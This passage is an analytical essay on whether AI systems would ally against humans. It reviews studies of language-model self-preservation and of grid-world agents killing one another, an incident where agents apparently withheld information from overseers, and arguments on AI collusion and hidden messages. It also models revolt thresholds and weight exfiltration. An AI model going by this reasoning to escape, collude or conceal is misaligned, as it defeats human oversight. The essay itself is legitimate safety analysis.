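To turn choices into a scale, the researchers gave each outcome a utility, μ, and a measure of how much the choices varied, σ. In a model of this kind, the chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B is

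P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

The broad order of preferences hardly changed between contexts. For example, saving a life ranked above receiving money, and money above debt. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between pairs of contexts averaged 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In a related test of preferences about countries, changing the writing task had a much larger effect than rewording the instructions.

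Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B kept the four self-preservation outcomes in the same order relative to one another in every context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lowest agreement between contexts was 0.8, which means that two neighbouring outcomes swapped places. Mistral Small 4's lowest was 0.4, which means that one outcome moved past two others. These changes are small, but four outcomes leave little room for larger ones.

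The survival outcomes moved more relative to the other outcomes. Between two contexts, they shifted by an average of 4.3 places out of 50 in Mistral and 2.5 in Qwen, but only 1.3 in Claude. The outcomes about AI power, including those about chips, shifted by 4.1 places in Qwen and 1.3 in Claude.

Trhlik and colleagues also compared each outcome's utility with that of receiving $1 million. For a typical self-preservation outcome, this ratio was 2.17 times as large in one context as in another, and for outcomes about AI power it was 2.31 times as large. A change in what a model is writing can therefore more than double its apparent willingness to trade money for its own survival, even though its weights and owner stay the same.

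The 50 outcomes included preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked this above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other contexts. Ranking restraint of an AI above a human life is alarming, but it is hardly what one would expect if the model supported AI systems in general, as people usually fear.

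The researchers did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what a reader wants. In the vlog, the model also writes in the voice of the person making the video, so a question about an attempt "to shut you down" may no longer be about the model. The study is therefore better evidence that a single measurement is unreliable than it is of what any of these models would do about a real shutdown.

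### Two agents with no food

A shortage gives AI systems a more direct reason to oppose one another. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes language-model agents on a grid where moving used two units of energy and staying still used one. An agent gained 50 units by finding a food source and died when its energy ran out. Agents could also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

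In a simulation with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini reproduced frequently and shared little. In a harsher test, the researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, or roughly twice as long by killing the other at once.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, game prompt |
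|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show the results when the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o attacked far less often. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that its attacks without the sentence may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could just as easily mean that GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the situation.

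All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 is less likely to be due to chance, since GPT-4o attacked in five trials and never shared, while Claude Haiku 3.5 shared in five and never attacked.

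A second test casts doubt on the idea that a single survival instinct explains the agents' behavior. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed for energy in half its trials, followed the instruction every time. Claude Haiku 3.5 had given its energy away, yet it followed the instruction in only a third of trials. Agents that entered the poison usually got less than half as far as they did on a safe path, so many probably died before reaching the treasure. Refusing to enter may therefore have been good planning, even if the agent wasn't trying to survive.

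The models tested are old, and Anthropic has since retired both Claude models. The scarcity was only a number in the prompt, much like the battery level in Claude's failed attempts to dock a robot, and an agent's "death" did not change the model's weights. But if shared weights created loyalty, two agents running on the same model should have been the least likely to kill each other. Both agents in each trial apparently ran on the same model, and GPT-4o still attacked in most of its trials.

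### Changing the owner and keeping the model

None of these studies kept a model the same while changing who really owned it or had access to it. OpenBrain and the energy in the grid world were fictional, and the overwork experiment changed only what its agents read. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GLM 4.7 does not isolate the effect of who controls a model, because the two also differ in their weights and training.

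Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found that none gave strong grounds for expecting models to behave the same way in real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality rather than the behaviour's likelihood. An experiment with real arrangements would partly address this weakness.

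Such an experiment has to take into account that two instances with the same weights and context behave alike on average, even if someone will delete one tonight and the other has a thousand backups. A trained model's situation can affect it only through its context or through later training.

Researchers could train 40 slightly different versions of a small open-weight model and keep one copy of each, with a real deletion date. They would test all 40, publish the weights of 20 chosen at random and cancel their deletion, then test all 40 again. Each version's weights would stay the same throughout, but one team could delete every copy of those 20 before publication and effectively nobody could afterward.

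During the tests, each agent would be able to look up true facts about its copies, its deletion date and who pays for its computing. It would then face harmless choices, such as how to grade a colleague's work or whether to give up some of its own computing time to keep a colleague running or employed. The colleague might be an AI in the same position, an AI in a different one or a human facing dismissal. If G is the AI loyalty gap, then

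effect of position = (change in G for published versions) − (change in G for unpublished versions)

Suppose the gap falls from 12 to 4 percentage points in the published versions and from 12 to 11 in the others. The effect would then be −8 − (−1) = −7 points. That would support the argument for an alliance, because agents favoured AI colleagues less once humans could no longer delete them. An effect close to zero would count against it.

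The comparison involves eight groups of runs, covering AI and human colleagues, before and after, for published and unpublished versions. To reduce its margin of error to five points when rates are near 50%, researchers would need about 3,100 runs in each group, or nearly 25,000 in total. They would need more if runs of the same version were very similar. Running that many is affordable with a small model, and Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices.

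Some agents should have no access to facts about their position. They ought to behave the same before and after publication, so any change would reveal a fault in the experiment. The others should keep notes and work for several weeks, because in a single short session a false file about the agent's owner would have the same effect as a true one. A real arrangement makes a difference over time because it keeps producing new text, such as a rejected request for computing time or a warning that the owner has stopped paying.

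The researchers would also have to decide what to threaten. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that whether an agent resists shutdown depends on what it treats as itself, which might be the model, an instance or a conversation. The researchers should therefore test threats to the session, the notes and the last copy of the weights separately.

This design would miss changes that owners make through training, which may be the main way ownership affects a model. Researchers could measure these changes by giving copies of one version to different organisations, letting each train its copy for its own purposes, and then repeating the tests. The developer of a closed model would have to help with a similar experiment, and outsiders would have to trust its word that it had not changed the model between rounds.

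## How the cases compare, and whether such systems would side together against humans

Nobody has run either of those experiments, so predictions about an alliance of AI systems have to be based on reasoning about what each system would gain from one. That gain depends on what the system has now.

### Seven positions

The ratings in this table are rough judgements from the cases.

| Case | Deletion | Modification | Scarcity | Dependence on particular people | Chance of leaving |
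|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired closed model (Claude Opus 3) | Low while Anthropic survives and keeps its promise | Low, since Anthropic has little reason to retrain it | High: newer models could use its servers | High: Anthropic's staff | Poor, unless someone steals or publishes it |
| Closed model on sale (Fable 5, Grok) | Low while it earns money | High: one company can change it for everyone | Moderate: customers pay for its chips | High: the owner, and governments that can give the owner orders | Poor |
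| Withheld closed model (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Unknown | High | High: it has no customers | High: OpenAI's staff | Poor |
| Open-weight model (DeepSeek-R1) | Almost none for the weights | High for any one copy, low for all of them together | Low for storage, high for running | Low: any of thousands of holders will do | People have already copied it |
| Task agent | High: the instance usually ends with the job, though a log may remain | High, through its instructions and notes | High: it has a fixed budget | High but brief: whoever set the job | Poor, though someone could restart its saved text |
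| Personal agent (Kyoshi) | Moderate: it depends on backups | High: the owner, the agent and some outsiders can edit its files | High: someone pays for the model every day | High: usually one owner | Good for the files, poor for a closed model's weights |
| Robot (Moxie) | Moderate: damage, wear or a closed server | Moderate, through its maker's updates | High: battery, parts and servers | High: the family and the maker | None for the body, possible for some software |

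These systems still have two things in common. None of them owns itself, so a person or company can always make decisions about it that it has no right to refuse. That might give a system with goals of its own a reason to want a different arrangement. They also all run on hardware that people build, power and repair, which gives such a system a reason to keep people alive and working, at least for now.

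In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity if they all aimed to. Readers disagreed about how long the AIs would need human labour. One pointed out that AIs that had killed everybody would need robots to run power stations, drive trucks and build more robots, and guessed that this would take at least many thousands of humanoid robots. Another replied that the AIs could live for decades off existing chips and scrap metal. That would reduce the work needed, but something would still have to replace broken parts, and robots can't yet do that for one another.

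The systems would benefit from different demands. Suppose they sent humans a joint list. If Opus 3 asked companies to release new models less often, old models would keep their servers for longer, but their successors would get fewer servers or never run. If the list asked companies to publish all weights, no owner could delete a popular model, but anyone could retrain it. A model that valued its present goals more than its continued existence might therefore prefer a secure server at Anthropic. A promise to store weights forever would help GPT-4o, but R1 doesn't need it and a task agent would gain nothing from it. Only a demand for more chips would help nearly all of them, and AI companies also want more chips.

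Some of these systems also benefit from the people who control them. A closed model on sale stays in service because its owner makes money from it, so both have an interest in revenue, even though the owner gives all the orders. The model's position resembles that of Wright's manager.

### How rivals might still reach a deal

The best arguments for an alliance apply even if the systems have different interests. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, by Thane Ruthenis, argues that AIs that cared nothing for each other could still make a deal that excluded humans. Ruthenis therefore thinks that a plan to control very powerful AIs by setting them against one another would fail. The plan is based on the idea that AIs whose goals differ from ours probably differ from each other too, so perhaps one could supervise another and report any plot.

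He describes several ways of doing it, one of which relies on prediction. He argues that as reasoners get better, their methods become more alike, because they are all trying to be right about the same world. Two excellent reasoners could each work out what the other would decide, much as two criminals who know each other well might give the police the same false alibi without having discussed it. Humans are like a third criminal whom the two know less well, and who gives a different story and gets caught, although neither of the others meant him any harm.

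Another way is for the AIs to build a successor together. If A and B have goals that assign values u_A and u_B to each outcome, the new system would pursue

U = w_A × u_A + w_B × u_B

where the weights w_A and w_B reflect what each side could bargain for. The AIs would then hand it their resources. Humans couldn't join, because people who had failed to align AI in the first place could not check whether the successor really contained their values. An AI that had solved the problem could help them, but it would have little reason to add another party to the division of the proceeds.

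The AIs could also hide messages in ordinary text, such as through odd word choices. Ruthenis accepts all these possibilities but thinks the argument doesn't need them. In his view, powerful parties often cooperate against weak ones because they can talk to each other more quickly and precisely. He imagines a tribe trying to play two colonial powers that hate each other against one another. The tribe makes one power a sensible offer, but before the next meeting, the two powers have met many times, used the offer to bargain with each other and found terms that suit them both better.

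History supports this argument less than the story suggests. A critic who replied to Ruthenis pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local peoples on several sides, and that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot, probably partly because of which colonists they sided with. But a commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* notes that the same European rivals divided up Africa and much of Asia more or less peacefully. The commenter expects that giving AIs different owners, or even telling them to compete, would protect humans no better. Both readings seem fair, since rival empires offered local peoples real opportunities but most of those peoples still lost their land.

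Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* responds to the hope that AIs would need property rights among themselves and would extend them to us. They argue that AIs could consistently respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without getting a reputation as a thief among other farmers.

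Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs might be able to trust each other in a way humans can't. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it meant to keep a promise. If that proved too hard, the AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to check. This is the most important step in the argument, because strangers with no court to enforce a deal have little reason to rely on it unless each can verify what the other will do.

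*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares the plan to have AIs watch one another to a few children governing a city of feuding sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the plan to come under the most pressure when the AIs are about to finish helping humans build an aligned superintelligence, because the misaligned AIs would then lose their last chance at power.

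These arguments concern systems far more capable than the ones in the table. They would hold even if the systems' situations had nothing in common, so they are harder to answer by pointing to differences between Opus 3 and R1. But those differences still matter, because they affect whether each system would prefer the deal to what it already has and whether the deal could be enforced.

### Humans on several sides

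Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models, expects future conflicts to set some AIs against others, with humans on several sides. He thinks it makes little sense to divide the future into "aligned" humans and "misaligned" AIs. For example, an AI that served North Korea's government would be aligned with North Korea but misaligned with the United States.

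In an outline of his case, Barnett notes that wealth, revenue and national power are usually distributed unequally, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. He therefore expects many AIs with comparable power, produced by different training runs and fine-tuned in different ways. He also doubts that AIs would merge into a single agent at the first opportunity. He expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

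He does worry about one part of the case for an alliance, that AIs might share a grievance if the law excluded all of them. He proposes giving them legal rights before that happens, which is a reasonable answer for AIs that want rights. But Opus 3 might want a right to keep running, and honoring each such right would take servers from other models.

Barnett's other main argument is that fighting is wasteful. An AI that wanted more resources could trade for them instead, and the weaker humans become, the less reason it has to fear them. Several people have objected that humans who can't fight an AI can still build a rival to it, and that the damage from a war might look tiny to a system that expected to gain most of the solar system. One critic argued that an AI with a temporary advantage might strike quickly, because humans with good AI help could soon learn to align its competitors. Barnett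 replied that this assumed a single group of misaligned AIs, which he disputed. But he agreed that a rapid change in power could be hard to settle peacefully.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines the argument about waste with the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. Two parties compete for a pot worth 1. Party A would win a war with probability q, and the war would cost the two sides k_A and k_B. A accepts any share x at least as good as fighting, and B accepts any x that leaves it at least as well off, so a deal exists when

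q − k_A ≤ x ≤ q + k_B

If A's chance of winning, q, is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both sides would prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Now suppose A thinks its chance is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is 0.5. A demands at least 0.7 and B offers at most 0.6, so they may fight even though both would have preferred some agreement.

Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between AIs and humans, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. Rapid improvement is another problem, because a side that will be stronger next year can't credibly promise to keep this year's terms. If the AIs have no cities, the two sides may also lack the obvious stopping points that limit human wars, such as a river or an agreement to spare cities. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, adds that some of the things two sides fight over can't be divided.

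All this makes war between AIs and humans more likely than Barnett suggests, but much of it also applies to deals between AIs. Two rapidly improving systems from rival companies would also have trouble measuring each other's strength and trusting each other's promises about the future. Unless they can inspect each other's minds, the model gives no reason to expect AIs to fight humans but not each other.

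Disunity among AIs makes a common front less likely, but it doesn't make people safe, because Goldstein thinks AIs could fight humans without being united. He describes a possible path from strikes at companies that use AI workers to shared research, collective votes and an AI police force. Even without such institutions, he thinks poorly coordinated AIs could wage something like a guerrilla war within a country, especially one with a weak government. His argument concerns systems roughly as powerful as humans. He argues that much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than people have with ants.

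### Why rival companies' systems would open up to one another

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay raised a more practical difficulty. Most powerful AIs will probably work for companies, and each company will inspect its own AI with all the tools it has, many of them also AI systems, to make sure it does what the company intends. Why would the same AI be transparent to a competitor's system?

To inspect a closed model's mind thoroughly, another system would presumably need its weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI both guard. An open-weight model such as R1 would be much easier to check, but the inspector could only be sure about the copy in front of it, because other copies might have been retrained to any extent. For the same reason, the makers of open-weight models can guarantee less about any given copy than the makers of closed models can.

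The commenter added that methods that help AIs trust each other would also help humans supervise them. If AIs plotted by email, a person could open an account, pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. If one AI could prove its intentions to another, its owner might demand the same proof. On this view, the harder it is for humans to align AIs, the harder it tends to be for AIs to conspire, so stories in which humans fail completely at alignment while AIs manage to conspire are less likely than they sound.

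Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective alignment techniques for granted, and that his essay had asked only whether AIs could win if they tried. The commenter replied that the argument didn't depend on such techniques, only on the link between the two problems. Another reader thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would outwit the inspection tools. Someone then asked why people wouldn't use AI to improve the tools at the same pace.

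The commenter seems right about the link, but it need not be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that AIs can understand proofs or designs that humans can't. If so, a method of building trust could work for AIs but be useless to their owners. For systems of roughly human ability, the commenter's argument is more convincing. The outcome might still be bad for people, because the commenter expected AIs to stay loyal to corporations and states, and nobody knows how to align those with humanity either.

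*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a post that works through Karnofsky's essay, tentatively raises a related doubt. The essay imagines hundreds of millions of AIs doing research and then turning on their employer, and the post argues that this leaves out the geopolitics and general messiness of the world around them. The objection seems fair, since the US government took Fable 5 offline within an evening, and a research company with hundreds of millions of AIs would presumably attract at least as much attention.

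Another objection to Ruthenis is based on how companies use software. A commenter with an engineering background described a system that reviews a treatment plan for a patient in intensive care, loses all memory of it and then assesses whether a building is stable. The system has no information about who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, and no time to consider hypothetical treaties. This description fits a short-task agent well but fits a personal agent poorly, because a personal agent has lasting notes, an email account and plenty of time.

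### What each system would gain by joining

The disagreement is easier to assess with a simple calculation. Suppose that a system's present situation is worth S to it. If it joins an alliance, it pays a cost c whatever happens. With probability p the alliance succeeds and leaves the system with W, and otherwise the system ends up with L. Joining is better than staying out when

pW + (1 − p)L − c > S

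As long as W is larger than L, this means that

p > (S + c − L) / (W − L)

The right-hand side is the system's threshold, the chance of success above which it gains by joining. The values below are invented, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome for a system.

| System | S: present situation | c: cost of joining | L: after failure | W: after success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
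| Closed model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Open-weight model | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Task agent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.875 |

The open-weight model has the lowest threshold for revolt because humans are least able to delete it. It would lose little if a revolt failed, since copies would survive on thousands of disks. A closed model should be more careful, because its owner can delete it after a failed revolt. People who expect AI systems to revolt to avoid being switched off might have guessed the opposite order.

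That result depends heavily on the value of W, which may be too high for R1 because DeepSeek has already lost control of the copies. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. If W is 0.65, the threshold reaches 1 and the model has no reason to join.

The robot's threshold is high because a conflict would interrupt its supply of electricity, parts and repairs, and because it would still need them after winning. If robots learned to repair each other, so that c fell to 0.05 and W rose to 1, the robot's threshold would be 0.55, the same as the closed model's.

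If Anthropic's promise to keep old weights adds 0.2 to the value of the closed model's situation both now and after a failed revolt, S becomes 0.7, L becomes 0.2, and the threshold rises from 0.55 to about 0.69. If Anthropic kept only the weights of models that had behaved well, L would stay at 0 and the threshold would be 0.75. This conditional promise would deter revolt slightly more, provided the model believed it.

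Rewards for informers work similarly. If a closed model could report the plot and receive a benefit of 0.2, it would compare joining with 0.7 instead of 0.5, and its threshold would again be 0.75. But the sociopaths in the story have a p close to 1, which exceeds any threshold below 1. A reward scheme might therefore work well with moderately capable AIs and then fail as they became stronger.

### The task agent and its successors

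With a threshold of 1.00, the task agent gains nothing even if victory is certain, because it will probably have ended before it could benefit. This changes if it cares about later instances of the same model.

Let a be the weight it gives to their interests, where 0 means none and 1 means that it counts them in full. Suppose that the later instances, taken together, have the same S, L and W as the closed model. The agent's own S is then 0.05 + 0.5a and its W is 0.1 + a, so that

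threshold = (0.1 + 0.5a) / (0.1 + a)

This assumes that the company would withdraw the model after a failed revolt. If it would keep the model in service anyway, the later instances lose nothing by the failure, L becomes 0.5a and

threshold = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5a)

| Weight on successors | Threshold if failure ends the model | Threshold if the model stays in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
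| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

A short-lived agent that otherwise has no reason to revolt might do so if it cares even a little about its successors, meaning later instances with the same weights. If it cares about them fully, it behaves almost exactly like a closed model. It is most willing to take risks when its successors wouldn't suffer for its failure. If it cared instead about the next generation of models, it might be content to let the company replace the model it runs on.

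### When one system's choice depends on another's

So far p, the chance of success, has been fixed, but it should grow as more systems join. Suppose it is 0.2 with one member, 0.35 with two, 0.5 with three and 0.65 with all four systems from the first set of invented values. If all four joined, the task agent and the robot would do better to leave, since 0.65 is below their thresholds. Their leaving would reduce the chance to 0.35, too low for the closed model. The open-weight model would then be alone with a chance of 0.2, so it would leave too.

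If the systems are more capable, the chance of success might be 0.35 for one acting alone, 0.6 for two together, 0.75 for three and 0.85 for four. The open-weight model then gains by acting alone. Once it acts, the closed model has a reason to join, because together they have a 0.6 chance and the closed model needs more than 0.55. The robot doesn't join, because it needs a chance above 0.875 and a third member would raise the chance only to 0.75. The task agent doesn't join either, because it never gains.

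This second outcome looks more like Barnett's prediction than a common front, since some AIs revolt and others are better off if the revolt fails. That is not very reassuring, because the two that joined still have a 60% chance of success despite the robot's refusal.

All of this assumes that a system can estimate its chances and cares about the result. It is doubtful that any current model has a value for S that stays the same from day to day, since changing the writing task more than doubled some models' apparent willingness to trade money for survival.

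### Goals that reach beyond survival

Someone who expects an alliance can reply that the threshold measures the wrong thing. A system might have a goal in the world, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and care about its own survival only because survival serves that goal. Two systems with very different exposures could then both see humans as an obstacle. The task agent might be willing to end after five minutes if the alliance's victory meant a century of theorem-proving.

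This is the strongest of the replies, and it shows that position alone can't settle the question. The formula still applies, but S, L and W now measure how well the goal does. The task agent would have a large W, and its threshold could be as low as any other system's.

But the reply requires goals that extend far beyond the current job. An agent that only wants to get one simulation running would gain nothing from having a century. The goals must also be easier to achieve without human control. Running a hospital well for its patients probably isn't, since the patients and most of the staff are people. Finally, the systems need a way to divide the results that each prefers to its present prospects. If A wants to fill every data centre with proofs and B wants to fill them with weather simulations, they're competing for the same chips.

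Two AIs that want the same chips may be able to share them. In a LessWrong exchange, one participant argued that two AIs with such large-scale goals would inevitably come into conflict. Another replied that they weren't in a zero-sum game, and that each might accept some risk of losing everything to the other if both could avoid being switched off by humans. The first responded that, to either AI, humans are another party with different goals, so one AI could ally with humans against the other. Which alliance forms depends on who can offer the better terms and keep to them, and therefore partly on whether the AIs can verify each other's promises.

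### One model in several positions

Another reply is that the table treats deployments of the same model as separate cases. Claude can be a product on sale, a task agent in an office, the model behind Kyoshi and the planner in a robot, all at the same time. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights but have different rules of access. If the instances see themselves as one party, the differences between their positions may do little to divide them.

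Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of instances as parts of "a single AI", provided that they work towards the same end and don't seriously compete. This definition leaves open whether real instances meet the condition. Barnett doubts that copies would unite automatically, since each might care about what happens to itself.

Shared weights would at least make a plot easier to keep secret. If each of n instances decides independently whether to tell a human, and each does so with probability r, then

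P(nobody tells) = (1 − r)^n

If r is 0.1% and the instances decide independently, the chance that nobody tells is about 30% for 1,200 instances and practically zero for 30,000. If all the instances make the same decision because they share weights and have nearly the same context, the chance is 99.9% however many there are. Rodriguez (2026) says that only a handful of the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents in the July incident considered telling a human, and that none did. Those agents could communicate with each other, so they were hardly deciding independently.

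The agents were also in almost the same position, working on an evaluation for the same company. Their behavior is therefore better evidence about agents that share a job than about an alliance between, say, a robot's planner and a personal agent. To apply the incident to such an alliance, someone would have to show that instances keep a common aim when their contexts differ, can reach each other, and would put that aim ahead of their own jobs. The grid-world experiment is weak evidence against this, since shared weights apparently didn't stop agents from killing each other.

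The reply also gives no reason to expect different models to unite. Even perfect loyalty among instances of Claude would unite only those instances, and OpenAI's models might treat them as competitors.

### Copying as a way to change position

The table describes systems' current positions, which could change. A closed model that copied its weights to a server outside its owner's control would gain some of R1's protection against deletion. Using the invented values, its threshold for joining an alliance would fall from 0.55 to about 0.30. Differences between positions could therefore shrink as systems moved out of the worse ones.

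Escape is itself a gamble, however. Suppose that it succeeds with probability e and leaves the model with the open-weight model's 0.6, that failure leaves it with 0, and that trying costs 0.05. The closed model gains by trying only if

0.6e − 0.05 > 0.5

which requires e to be above about 0.92. That is higher than the 0.55 it needs to join an alliance, because the prize is smaller. A model that can escape with near certainty may have no need of allies, and one that can't may prefer to stay where it is.

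Copying a large model also takes time and hardware. The sizes of the leading closed models aren't public, but a file as large as R1, at 671 GB, would take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A company watching its network ought to notice that. Someone would then have to rent out the chips to run the copy.

An escaped copy of Claude would also be worse off than R1 in one important way, because the owner and probably the police would be looking for the stolen copy, while nobody is looking for R1, whose holders have a licence. The original would still be on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic would now have a good reason to retrain or delete it, so a model that cared about the original would have put it in a worse position by copying itself.

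This reply supports the idea of a general alliance only if many kinds of system could copy what they care about, find somewhere to run the copy and keep its goals intact. Copying is easiest for a personal agent and hardest for a robot. An escaped copy that found a host would depend on that host for chips and money, and the host could retrain it.
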